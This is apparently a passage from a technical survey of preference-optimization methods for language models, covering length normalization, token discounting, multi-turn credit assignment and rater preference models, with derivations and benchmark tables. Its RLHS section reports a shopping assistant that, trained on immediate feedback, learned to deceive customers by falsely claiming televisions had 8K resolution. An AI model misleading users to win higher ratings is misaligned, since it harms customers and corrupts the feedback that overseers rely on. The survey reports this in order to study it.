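Meng and colleagues' method, SimPO, scores a response by the average log-probability of its tokens and does without a reference model:

loss = −log σ((β / |y₁|) log π(y₁ | x) − (β / |y₂|) log π(y₂ | x) − γ)

Here γ is the margin by which the preferred response should win. Adding 0.01 to every token's score now raises both averages by 0.01, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

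On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO's length-adjusted win rate was 3.8 to 6.4 points higher than DPO's in all four main settings, and its answers were often longer, by up to 26%. Without the division by length, this win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9% with a Mistral 7B base model, and the model wrote long, repetitive text. This shows that SimPO needs the division, but it is only weak evidence about DPO, whose scores start differently. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a 100-token response has a log-probability of −69 and a 60-token response has −42, so without the division, SimPO's score for the longer one starts 27 lower. In DPO, both scores start at zero because the reference model's log-probabilities cancel them.

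Developers can also average DPO's log-ratios over the tokens in a response. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of such losses, and *Limite 1B* (2026) uses one with β = 5. This gives each token a weight of 0.05 in a 100-token response and 0.005 in a 1,000-token response.

Lu and colleagues' SamPO does something similar by sampling. If the responses have 100 and 60 tokens, it draws 60 log-ratios from the longer one and compares their sum with the sum for the shorter one:

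score of y = β × (sum of T log-ratios drawn at random from y), where T is the length of the shorter response

SamPO's score for a response is, on average, T times the response's mean log-ratio. Because T depends on the other response in the pair, the same response can get different scores in different comparisons, and no single reward function could produce them all. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, SamPO raised the length-adjusted win rate from DPO's 23.2% to 32.0% and cut the average answer from 422 to 375 tokens. But in *BA-DPO*'s MultiPref experiments, SamPO's answers were longer than DPO's.

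Averaging token scores models raters accurately only if they judge quality per token. Suppose one response to the career question lists four ideas worth 5 points each, and another adds a fifth idea of the same length worth 3. The fifth idea raises the total from 20 to 23 but lowers the average from 5 to 4.6. A rater who had asked for five ideas would be unlikely to prefer the list of four, even though its average is higher.

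An average is also no longer a return, and this breaks the derivation of DPO. With each sum of log-ratios divided by the response's length, the difference between two responses under the optimal policy becomes

[r(x, y₁) − V_soft(x)] / |y₁| − [r(x, y₂) − V_soft(x)] / |y₂|

and the soft value cancels only if the lengths are equal. Suppose a 100-token response and a 60-token response both earn 3. If the soft value is 2, their averages are 0.010 and 0.017, which favors the shorter one. If it is 4, they are −0.010 and −0.017, which favors the longer one. Raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model would choose each half the time in both cases. A policy that fits the averaged loss is therefore not, in general, the soft-optimal policy for the raters' rewards.

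Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derive SimPO, except for its averaging and margin, from an objective that rewards the policy for staying random, like the one behind contrastive preference learning. They call those two parts "post-hoc empirical modifications". *DPO Unchained* (2025) defends averaging with a more general theory of human choice, on the grounds that people state preferences about responses while the model assigns probabilities to tokens. The theory allows a correction for length but doesn't show that raters make one.

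### Discounting later tokens

Shao and colleagues propose D²PO, which multiplies each token's log-ratio by a weight that shrinks with its position t:

score = sum of γ^t × β log [π(token | prefix) / π_ref(token | prefix)]

This γ is a discount factor, unrelated to SimPO's margin, and a value of 0.98 usually works best. If discounting starts at the response's first token, the constant of 0.01 per token separates the 100-token and 60-token responses by 0.08 instead of 0.4.

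Unlike averaging, discounting has a derivation. With a discounted future, the log-ratio of the optimal policy is r + γV_soft(s′) − V_soft(s). Summing these terms with weights γ^t cancels the intermediate values and leaves the discounted reward minus the prompt's soft value. But the timing of the reward then matters. With γ = 0.98, 3 points earned at the last token count for 0.91 in a 60-token response and 0.41 in a 100-token one. A 3-point penalty shrinks in the same way, so a bad response loses less if it is long.

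Shao and colleagues justify the discount with two observations of models, that DPO changes the probabilities of early tokens most and that later tokens are easier to predict. But ordinary DPO already credits an early token with what it makes possible later, so we would expect large early changes even if raters cared equally about every part of the text.

Both methods used β = 0.1 in the main comparison. An appendix adds DPO with β = 0.01, which closes much of the gap. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard.

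| Model | Benchmark | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.01 | D²PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval 2 | 47.6% | 49.9% | 53.5% |
| | Arena-Hard | 42.4% | 45.2% | 47.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval 2 | 53.4% | 57.1% | 59.7% |
| | Arena-Hard | 56.7% | 65.2% | 66.4% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | AlpacaEval 2 | 53.3% | 57.3% | 62.1% |
| | Arena-Hard | 59.0% | 63.6% | 62.3% |

The smaller β is the fairer comparison, because D²PO starts counting positions at the beginning of the prompt. After a 100-token prompt, the first response token has a weight of 0.13, so β = 0.1 acts like β = 0.013. Starting the count at the response worked less well, although prompt length presumably doesn't affect which tokens matter to a rater.

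Shao and colleagues also found that values of γ above 1 usually did worse than DPO, which they take as a sign that early tokens are crucial. But with γ = 1.02, the token at position 500 has a weight of about 20,000, and a weight that large could ruin training regardless of what raters care about.

### Better theory of raters or better training?

The benchmark gains are weak evidence that people judge by averages or by early tokens. In the experiments where models trained on their own responses, reward models chose the preferred responses and GPT-4 models judged the results. Shao and colleagues also had four people compare outputs from D²PO and DPO. D²PO won 116 of 200 comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 prompts and lost 48, with the rest tied. This is evidence that D²PO's answers are better, but it doesn't show how the evaluators weighed early and late tokens.

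Several results suggest that the corrections mainly regularize training, meaning they keep the model from fitting accidental patterns in the data. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) divides the summed score by response length because a model could otherwise separate the responses in its 447 style pairs by length alone. An ordinary regularizer can also change output length without changing how token scores are combined. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, adding a small imitation term to DPO raised the median output from 75 to 156 characters.

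SimPO's results also depend heavily on the training data. A model that Lu and colleagues trained with SimPO on a dialogue dataset gave replies averaging 15 tokens, and one was just "Sure!". When Shao and colleagues used SimPO to train Llama 3 on responses from other models, it won only 0.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. These failures would be surprising if averaging described raters correctly, though poor settings could explain some of them.

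To learn whether people sum or average, researchers would need to measure the parts of a response separately. Fitting a summed and an averaged reward model to the same labels would not be enough, because the last token's reward can depend on the whole response, which lets a sum reproduce any score, including an average. Researchers could have people rate individual statements, then ask others to compare responses built from those statements. Adding a useful statement that is weaker than the rest should help a response if raters sum and hurt it if they average. To test discounting, researchers could move a wrong date within a list of unrelated facts. With a discount factor of γ = 0.98 per token, an error at the start should lower the score about seven and a half times as much as the same error 100 tokens later.

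Training experiments could isolate the regularizing effect. If both responses in every pair have n tokens, averaging with a given β is the same as summing with β/n. A gain that remains on such pairs after tuning β for both methods can't come from a better account of how raters treat length. For discounting, a developer could assign D²PO's weights to tokens in random order. If the gain remained, token position would not explain it.

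## What do people compare when the conversation continues?

A chat usually continues after a response's end-of-sequence token, and some responses leave more to gain from the user's next reply than others. Partial return and regret are guaranteed to predict the same label only when nothing of value can follow either response, so they can predict different labels for a single turn of a conversation.

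Suppose a user asks how to regain enthusiasm for their career. One response lists five generic ideas. The other is a question about what the user does for a living, which doesn't help the user by itself but allows a tailored list in the next turn.

| First response | Reward of this turn | Best reward still to come | Total | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic list | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
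| Question | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

A rater chooses the question 12% of the time when judging this turn by partial return and 88% of the time when judging it by regret.

### Maximizing one turn at a time

Knox and colleagues (2023) discuss how developers of chat models such as ChatGPT and DeepMind's Sparrow collect labels on single turns and fit a score to them. The developers then train the model to produce the highest-scoring response at each turn, ignoring how that response affects later turns. In reinforcement learning, this amounts to setting the discount factor to zero.

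If the score is a reward, a discount factor of zero is hard to justify. Rewards in a task with several steps normally add up, and a policy that maximizes only the next reward will give the generic list. We also can't infer the right discount factor from the labels. Each side of a single-turn comparison contains one reward, and discounting affects only later rewards, so the same reward function fits the labels whatever the discount factor is. But the best response depends on the discount factor, γ. The list is worth 2 + γ and the question is worth 5γ, so the question is better only if γ is above 0.5.

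If the score is an optimal advantage, the same procedure is correct. The question's advantage already includes the value of the tailored list it makes possible. The best action in any state has an advantage of zero, so a policy that always chooses the best action expects its later advantages to total zero after any response, and discounting doesn't change that total. Developers would run the same code and get the same model, but they would no longer need to justify ignoring later turns.

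Choosing the highest-scoring response at each turn also avoids a problem with constants that comparisons can't determine. Raters compare responses that follow the same conversation, so a reward model could add 10 points to every response in conversations where the user is angry and still fit the labels. The extra points don't change which response scores highest at a given turn, but a policy trained to maximize the sum of scores over several turns could learn to make users angry.

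Knox and colleagues' argument gives the training procedure a consistent interpretation, but it requires raters to know how good the rest of the conversation could be after each response. Their evidence that people judge by regret comes from a simple grid world, where the best continuation is much easier to work out than in a conversation.

### Choosing a turn and choosing its tokens

Knox and colleagues' argument is about whole turns, because they treat the complete response as the action and the choice of tokens as a separate problem within it. PPO can use the score it gives the last token in the same way whether that score is a reward or an optimal advantage.

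The zero discount factor therefore applies between turns, so a response gets no credit for what happens later in the conversation. Within a response, developers usually don't discount at all, so an early token gets full credit for a good ending.

A developer might still want a true reward function, for example to let a model learn from the long-term outcomes it experiences. Knox and colleagues suggest learning one under the regret model, but the known method must recalculate an approximate optimal advantage each time the reward function changes during training. They describe this as an open research challenge for tasks as complex as those of language models.

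### Labels that wait for the next turn

Letting the conversation continue before asking for a label avoids relying on the rater's foresight. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, did this for ambiguous factual questions, such as those about "football", which means different sports to different users. A direct answer can be about the wrong sport, while a clarifying question can lead to the right answer for each user.

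Zhang and colleagues took their training data from questions that people had typed into Google, with answers from several annotators. For each query, a model proposed six clarifying questions. Simulated users, each assigned one target answer, replied to each question, and another model then answered the original query. Zhang and colleagues ranked the clarifying questions by how many users got their target answer, and used the rankings as labels for DPO. For comparison, they also trained on the same candidates with labels from Starling, an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn comparisons.

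The models were tested on 1,960 questions from AmbigQA, of which 1,172 were ambiguous. The table gives F1, a score that combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the expected answers it finds.

| Base model | Before DPO | DPO, single-turn labels | DPO, labels after a further turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
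| Gemma 7B | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Labeling responses after the next turn improved F1 by 4.4 to 5.6 points over the single-turn labels. However, the new labels also drew on the correct answers. The Starling reward model had access to neither those answers nor the later turns, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from looking ahead. It also doesn't test human foresight, because no person labeled the clarifying questions.

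The simulated users may have made the clarifying questions look more useful than they would be in practice. During testing, GPT-4 played the user and was given the answer that user wanted. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained the answer, but a reply could still hint at it. With Llama 2, the new labels raised F1 from 31.0 to 38.3 even on unambiguous questions, where there should be little to clarify. The researchers take this as a sign that clarifying questions help models find the right answer in general, but F1 would also rise if training favored questions likely to draw out hints.

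All the models in the table ask a question every time, which would annoy many users. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained another version that could ask or answer, with ties going to the direct answer. They report that its decisions about when to ask were 3% more accurate than those of existing methods. With Llama 2, its accuracy on when to answer directly was 61.9%, compared with 60.1% for the better of two existing methods and 55.4% for chance. One of those methods agreed with people more often than the new version did about which questions were ambiguous (59.0% to 53.7%). But even when a question is ambiguous, asking for clarification helps little if the model can't use the reply.

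Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, look further ahead. They score a response by simulating the conversation that follows it and scoring the result:

score of a response = average over simulated continuations of the whole conversation's reward

The conversation's reward combines task success with a rating of how engaging the assistant was, minus a penalty for length. Each response's score is a turn-level Q-value. It assumes that the current model continues the conversation with the simulated user, whereas an optimal advantage assumes the best possible continuation. The scores serve only to compare responses to the same conversation so far, so no outcome is counted several times, as it would be if Q-values were added up.

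In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One response gives code with extra steps the user didn't request, and the other first asks about the user's requirements. A language model judging helpfulness prefers the code. Scoring the responses on the task alone gives both zero, because the code is wrong and the question contains no code. Simulating two or three more turns gives the question a much higher score.

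Wu and colleagues also trained models on a document-writing task with the same reward but different amounts of lookahead. Scoring responses by looking one to three turns ahead led to better documents than scoring only the immediate response. This comparison isolates the effect of later turns better than Zhang and colleagues' does, although a language model again simulated the user.

In a study of 201 real users writing documents with an assistant, CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. The other assistants were the original Llama model and the same model instructed to be proactive. Neither had been trained on immediate rewards, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from looking ahead.

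A model can also ask for clarification when it doesn't need to. On a separate set of questions, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% for the original model. But it gave a direct answer to only 72% of the unambiguous ones, down from 90%.

### When the rater's expectations are wrong

Raters who judge a single turn have to rely on what they expect to happen next. The bootstrapped return of Marklund and Van Roy adds this expectation to the reward so far:

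P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = σ([sum of r over τ₁ + V(end₁)] − [sum of r over τ₂ + V(end₂)])

Here V is the future reward the rater expects, even if that expectation is wrong. In the career example, a rater who expects a tailored list after the question gives the question a total of 5, compared with 3 for the generic list. Another rater, who has only seen assistants that ask one question after another, expects just 1 point to follow and gives the question a total of 1. The two raters want the same thing, but the first would choose the question 88% of the time and the second 12%.

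Marklund and Van Roy propose learning the reward function and the rater's beliefs together. They simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a grid, but only one of them believed that the grid wrapped around. The two gave different labels, but the algorithm recovered the same reward function from each. In chess, a player might prefer clips in which the opponent loses a queen. Such an algorithm could attribute that preference to the player's beliefs about how to win, rather than to a goal of capturing queens for its own sake.

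The table shows when a learner recovers the rater's goals from unlimited data, according to Marklund and Van Roy. For raters who judge by optimal advantage, the two researchers assume that the learner knows how the environment works.

| How the rater judges | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes optimal advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | yes | no | yes |
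| Optimal advantage | only if the rater's beliefs are correct | only if the rater's beliefs are correct | only if the rater's beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | no | no | yes |

Partial return is a special case of the bootstrapped model in which V is zero everywhere. A learner that assumes partial return can infer the wrong rewards even if the rater's beliefs are accurate. Suppose one action earns 0.5 but leads to a state with a value of −1, and another earns 0 but leads to a state with a value of 1. The rater will usually choose the second action. If the dataset contains many such pairs, the learner will conclude that the second action has the higher immediate reward.

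This solution is hard to apply to chat because every response leads to a different transcript. On a grid, many paths lead to the same square, so the algorithm can learn how the rater values that square separately from the steps that led there. In chat, a score of 3 from single-turn comparisons could mean that the rater saw 3 points of reward in the response, or that they saw none and expected 3 points later. Labels on finished conversations would help, because they leave nothing for the rater to predict.

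In chat, seeing a response can also change what the rater believes, a problem Marklund and Van Roy leave to later work. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this gives an assistant an incentive to mislead. If raters score a response by the outcome they expect, an assistant can earn a higher score by making them too optimistic.

They tested this with a shopping assistant. A customer needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and only the assistant can see which of three models have it. The customer's true utility is −1 for buying a model without the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable model, the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

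A language model played the customer and supplied the labels. When it gave feedback right after the conversation, training raised the simulated customer's satisfaction but pushed true utility below zero. In one example, the trained assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the simulated customer instead makes a decision and learns how it turned out before giving feedback. With this method, both satisfaction and true utility rose during training.

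Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with the two kinds of assistant, both based on Llama 3 8B. Participants rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Training feedback | Rating before outcome (1–5) | Rating after outcome (1–5) | True utility | Regretted purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

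People rated the assistants almost the same before the outcome, so they could not tell which one would serve them better. This is direct evidence against assuming that raters foresee the consequences of a response. But the participants could not check what the assistant told them. Professional raters who could look up the facts would probably have caught many of the false claims without seeing the outcome.

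Liang and colleagues argue that even a flawed simulation of outcomes removes the incentive to mislead, as long as it doesn't depend on what the assistant told the customer. A false claim about resolution may lead the customer to buy the television, but it can't improve the television's resolution in the simulation.

### Why random replies break the DPO derivation

A natural next step is to label whole conversations and train on them with DPO, but Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO for two responses to the same prompt. Those responses share a normalizing term that is impractical to compute, and it cancels when they are compared. In a conversation, the user's replies add terms that don't cancel.

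To see this, take a whole turn as the action a. The next state s′ also contains the user's reply, or a tool's output, and the model can't control it. The formula for the optimal policy then contains an average over possible replies:

β log [π∗(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + E[V_soft(s′)] − V_soft(s)

When we add up the turns, each V_soft(s) meets the average from the turn before instead of the value of the reply that actually came. The difference remains in the sum:

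sum of log-ratios = total reward − V_soft(prompt) − luck

luck = sum over replies of (V_soft(s′) − E[V_soft(s′)])

Chance can affect two conversations with the same prompt differently, so subtracting one sum from the other doesn't cancel its effect. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* therefore restricts its multi-turn DPO loss to cases where the next state is certain, such as when a model runs its own code on a math problem. A live web search or a conversation with a customer doesn't meet this condition.

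The error can reverse which action the model prefers. Suppose a direct answer is always worth 1. If the model asks a clarifying question instead, the user provides useful details a quarter of the time, leading to a result worth 8, and otherwise leaves, which is worth 0. Asking is therefore worth 2 on average. If the reference model chooses each action half the time and β is 1, the optimal policy asks the question 73% of the time.

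If raters compare finished conversations by total reward, a conversation in which the model asks the question beats a direct answer 99.9% of the time when the user gave details, but only 27% of the time when the user left. Overall it wins 45% of comparisons, so a model trained with DPO learns to ask only 45% of the time. This happens because, under the logistic function, a lead of 7 points counts for little more than a lead of 3, so the rare large success can't make up for the frequent small losses.

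Treating the whole transcript as one long response doesn't solve the problem, because DPO's formula for the optimal policy raises the probability of every high-reward transcript, including the user's part. In the example, the formula would give the conversation with useful details a probability of more than 99%, although users provide details only a quarter of the time. The approach looks valid because the user's words have the same probability under the policy and the reference model, so they drop out of the log-ratio.

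The derivation does work if raters judge by regret. A rater who uses the soft version of regret doesn't penalize the question when the user leaves, so the question wins 73% of comparisons whatever the user does, and DPO learns the optimal policy. The two preference models were interchangeable for finished responses to one prompt, but here the DPO loss is correct only under the regret model.

### Giving credit to turns

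Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, avoid the problem by working with numerical rewards and averaging over the user's replies. Their method, REFUEL, picks a point in a conversation, samples two responses from the current policy, and continues both conversations to the end with a simulated user. A reward model scores the two results. The difference between the scores is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the difference between the responses' Q-values, and REFUEL fits the policy to it:

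loss = ((1/η) × [log-ratio of response 1 − log-ratio of response 2] − [reward of conversation 1 − reward of conversation 2])²

The log-ratios compare the new policy with the previous one, and 1/η plays the role of β. The average minimizes squared error, so random variation averages out over many samples. In the example, the difference between asking and answering is 7 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise, which averages to the correct value of 1.

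REFUEL also trains on conversations that the current policy has conducted. Many developers instead take stored conversations and train only on the last turn. The model then learns to continue conversations that another model began, and may do badly at continuing its own.

Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 70B generating the user's turns. GPT-4 compared the resulting conversations with the original model's on 500 prompts. They adapted REBEL, a method with the same kind of squared loss, in four ways, and the table shows the two versions with the highest averages.

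| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Average of five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, last turn, stored conversations | 51.2% | 42.6% | 46.8% | 45.8% |
| REBEL, every turn, stored conversations | 58.3% | 53.8% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| REBEL, last turn, own conversations | 55.2% | 54.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| REFUEL, first round | 54.6% | 57.8% | 59.4% | 56.3% |

REFUEL beat the DPO version by a wide margin, but its average was only about two points higher than REBEL's, which is roughly the standard error of a single win rate with 500 prompts. The clearer pattern is that REFUEL did relatively better later in the conversation. The method still requires interpreting labels, because the reward model that scores the conversations has to be trained on them.

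Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *SWEET-RL*, learn turn-level credit from comparisons of whole conversations. In their main task, an assistant writes a Python function for a simulated colleague who knows the details and answers questions about them. Hidden tests decide whether the function works. The conversation that does better on the tests becomes the preferred one, and a critic learns an advantage for each turn:

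loss = −log σ(β × sum of A over preferred turns − β × sum of A over rejected turns)

The advantage A of a turn is the average log-ratio of its tokens, so the method averages over the tokens in each turn and then sums over turns. Without the averaging, the trained assistant wrote shorter and shorter responses, and its success rate fell to 3.6%. The loss also doesn't account for luck, since a helpful reply from the colleague can make the assistant's earlier turns look better than they were.

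During training, the critic is given the correct code, which the assistant never receives. The trained critic ranks 16 possible responses at each turn, and ordinary DPO trains the assistant on pairs from the top and bottom halves of the ranking. With Llama 3.1 8B, this gave a success rate of 40.4%, compared with 34.4% for DPO on whole conversations. When the critic wasn't given the code, the rate was 31.2%. Assigning credit to turns was therefore not enough to beat whole-conversation DPO. An untrained language model given the code also judged individual turns poorly, so the critic seems to need both the code and the training.

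*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) uses preferences instead of rewards to define a turn's Q-value, which measures how the conversation that follows the turn would fare in a comparison with one that another policy conducts from the beginning. The goal is then to win comparisons rather than to maximize average reward. In the example with the clarifying question, the direct answer wins 55% of comparisons, so a policy with this goal should favor it even though the question has a higher average reward. Whether DPO's 45% is an error depends on which goal the developer has.

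### Turn-level credit for agents

Work on agents, which use tools over many turns to complete a task, faces the same problem. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) forms each new state by adding the latest action and the environment's feedback to the old state, so any randomness in the feedback affects every later decision. The rewards here usually come from the task rather than from human raters, so the results can help determine which unit should get the credit but provide little evidence about what people judge.

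Several methods treat a turn as the unit of credit. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes Turn-PPO, which counts a complete response and the environment's feedback as one action. It also reports that in tutoring and recommendation, credit that a model infers implicitly for each turn is competitive with a separately trained turn-level critic and takes far less compute. *CAPO* (2026) argues that earlier methods usually adjusted either the credit or the probability ratio used to correct for old data, but not both. It sets both at the level of complete actions. This extends to agents GSPO's principle that the unit of the update should match the unit of the reward.

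*TreeHCA* (2026) estimates a turn's credit from what happens after it. It branches a conversation into several continuations and passes their final rewards back up the tree. It explores branches that are likely to be informative more than others, and to compensate, it gives them less weight when calculating credit. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) instead compares steps taken in similar situations, because an agent rarely reaches exactly the same situation twice, and gives closer matches more weight. Its experiments used models with only 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

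*VETTA* (2026) uses a critic with one part that estimates the advantage of each complete response and another that estimates the advantage of each token. The method subtracts the average token advantage within a response from each token's advantage, then adds the response's advantage. Suppose a response has an advantage of 0.6 and its three tokens have advantages of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.1. Subtracting the token average of 0.1 and adding 0.6 gives 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6. These still average 0.6, so the token scores divide credit within the response without changing its overall advantage.

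## How much does assuming the wrong preference model matter in practice?

Most developers assume that raters judge by partial return. If raters judge by regret instead, a developer who fits a function to their labels will learn an advantage function and mistake it for a reward function. For finished responses to the same prompt, this mistake doesn't change the predicted labels, and Knox and colleagues argue that it also doesn't affect the usual training of chat models. It can do harm elsewhere, and experiments in small grid worlds and on language models give some idea of how much.

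### The evidence from people

The main human evidence for the regret model comes from a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. In 2022, Knox and colleagues recruited people online, taught them the game with rewards in dollars, and asked them to compare pairs of short routes. The van gained 50 dollars at its destination, lost 50 if it hit a sheep, and usually paid a dollar or more for each step. After removing participants who misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

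They then gave each preference model the true rewards and measured how well it predicted the choices. The average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The regret model assigned a probability of roughly 57% to the choices people made, and the partial return model assigned roughly 54%. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the route that improved the van's position more, which partial return cannot explain.

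The choice of preference model mattered most when data were scarce. With about 90 comparisons or fewer, reward functions learned under the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned under the partial return model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. However, the partial return model did so only with a second batch of pairs, which the researchers had collected solely to improve its results. Without that batch, it did worse than a policy that moved at random.

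Labels can fit a preference model more closely without producing a better policy. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed people each route's regret or partial return, the reward functions learned from their labels with the matching model were generally better than those learned from a control group's labels. Training people to judge by regret also improved the learned reward functions. Training them to judge by partial return also made their labels fit that model more closely, but the reward functions learned from those labels performed comparatively poorly.

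No published study seems to have run such a test on people's judgments of language-model responses. Researchers would need pairs on which the two preference models disagree, and they would need to know how much reward people attach to each piece of text. They knew the rewards in the delivery game because they set them themselves.

### Treating an advantage as a reward

Knox and colleagues (2023) examined what happens when an algorithm treats an advantage as a reward. With the exact optimal advantage, the mistake does no harm, because the advantage is a shaped version of the reward and has the same optimal policy. The mistake can even speed up learning. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, learned faster from advantages estimated from 100,000 comparisons than from the true rewards.

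The best action's exact advantage is always zero, but its learned score rarely is, because adding the same constant to every action's score doesn't change comparisons between equally long clips. In the corridor from the introduction, a step toward the exit has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2. Suppose training adds 1.5 to both, giving scores of 1.5 and −0.5. A policy that takes the highest-scoring action still walks straight to the exit. But a policy trained with the scores as rewards can step away and back for a total of 1, and repeat this forever.

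Knox and colleagues compared these two uses in 90 small gridworlds, with labels that a program generated from regret. When they shifted the scores in each state so that the best action scored exactly zero, the two uses performed identically. They don't recommend the shift in general, because it can do damage if people judge by partial return. In the corridor, for example, every step has a true reward of −1, so the shift would turn every reward into zero and remove any reason to head for the exit.

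Without the shift, the result depended on *loops*, which are paths that start and end in the same state. If some loop has a positive total, the policy keeps circling, and if every loop has a negative total, it heads for a state that ends the task. Either behavior can be right, since the best policy never finished in a third of the gridworlds and did finish in the rest.

Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 tests with different amounts of data, clip lengths and levels of noise in the labels. The two uses performed differently in only 75. The researchers correctly predicted the better one in 73 of those from the sign of the best loop's total. In the other two, both policies were near-optimal. The mistake therefore did not affect performance in 93% of the tests, but that rate may not hold for larger tasks, since these grids had at most ten squares.

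A less drastic fix is to include clips that run past the end of the task, where every further step earns zero reward. In 30 other gridworlds, including these clips moved the best score in each state closer to zero. Without them, policies trained with the scores as rewards performed poorly. The researchers warn that even with these clips, training often leaves an arbitrary bias toward or against finishing the task.

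### What carries over to text

Strict loops cannot occur in text because prefixes never repeat. The closest equivalent is a model writing the same sentence again and again. Each copy creates a new prefix, but a network may give all the copies nearly the same score.

The bias about when to finish a response can remain, because it requires only that responses differ in length. If the token scores contain a surplus, a policy trained to maximize their sum is rewarded for writing more, as in the length effects described earlier. A standard reward model avoids this problem by giving the whole response one score.

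DPO's log-ratios avoid this problem for a different reason. When they serve as rewards, every prefix has a soft value of zero, as every prompt does, provided the developer keeps the same β and reference model. This is the soft counterpart of a best action that scores zero. The warning therefore applies mainly when a separate network scores each token and a training algorithm sums the scores. It also applies to scores for turns of a conversation. If turns tend to score above zero, a policy that maximizes their sum is rewarded for prolonging the conversation.

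### Regret relative to the model that wrote the text

The regret model usually assumes that the best possible behavior follows each action. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, object that datasets often contain the behavior of several policies, many of them far from optimal. Suppose a skilled robot earns 20 if it turns left, while a clumsy one fails on the left but earns 10 on the right. Clips of the two robots will suggest opposite preferences. An algorithm that assumes optimal behavior after each turn has to attribute the conflict to chance in the environment.

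Policy-labeled preference learning (PPL) records which policy produced each clip, called the *behavior policy* and written μ. When PPL calculates the regret of an action, it assumes that μ, rather than the best possible policy, chooses the actions that follow.

Cho and colleagues tested PPL on six simulated robot tasks with four datasets each. PPL had a higher success rate than contrastive preference learning in 22 of the 24 comparisons. But a method that first learns a reward function beat PPL in 10 of the 24, even though a program had produced the labels by estimating regret, which favored the regret model.

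Kim and colleagues adapted PPL to language models as Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO). They acknowledge that PPL's original motivation is weaker for text, because once a token is chosen the next prefix is certain, so luck can't be mistaken for skill. They appeal instead to the psychological research described earlier on how people imagine outcomes.

RePO's regret has a convenient form. The derivation of DPO showed that a policy other than the optimal one loses β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. The same is true at every later token, and these losses add up:

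negative regret of a token = β log [π∗(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] − β × (expected sum of KL(μ ‖ π∗) over later prefixes)

The first part is DPO's token log-ratio. The second part, which is new, lowers a token's score if μ is likely to generate a poor continuation after it.

In the earlier two-token example, where only "aa" earns a reward, an opening "a" had a log-ratio of 0.357. Suppose the reference model also generated the data. After "a", the reference model produces the rewarded token half the time, while the optimal policy does so 80% of the time. The divergence between them is 0.223, and subtracting it lowers the score of the opening "a" to 0.134. An opening "b" keeps its score of −0.560, because no token after it affects the reward.

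This changes the predictions for finished responses. "ab" and "ba" both earn no reward, so partial return predicts a tie. Under RePO's regret, "ab" totals −0.783 and "ba" totals −0.560, so the model predicts that raters will prefer "ba" 56% of the time. "ab" is penalized once because a mistake was likely after "a" and again because the mistake happened. A rater reading two finished texts has no obvious reason to penalize it twice.

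Computing the second part exactly would require sampling many continuations from every prefix. RePO instead uses the one continuation in the dataset, and it replaces the sum over later tokens with an average:

score of a token = β log [π / π_ref] + β × (average of log [π / μ] over the later tokens)

Averaging keeps the extra term on a manageable scale, but in a long response it makes the term far smaller than the sum in the theory. When the developer doesn't know μ, a variant called RePO_det sets it to 1, as if the writer had been certain to produce the observed text. This leaves only the average of log π.

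### Results on Qwen and Llama models

Kim and colleagues trained small Qwen3 models on two kinds of data. For general instructions, four other Qwen models each answered about 16,000 UltraFeedback prompts. For math, one Qwen model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and the researchers paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on math data, but used only RePO_det with it because Llama divides text into tokens differently from Qwen.

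Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) is another important comparison besides DPO. It learns from responses marked individually as good or bad, and its loss function draws on psychological research into how people weigh gains and losses. KTO uses the reference model but not μ. The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard and accuracy on the two math benchmarks.

| Model | Benchmark | DPO | KTO | RePO | RePO_det |
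|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Arena-Hard | 23.4% | 30.4% | 27.1% | 26.6% |
| | GSM8K | 77.3% | 79.7% | 80.5% | 80.7% |
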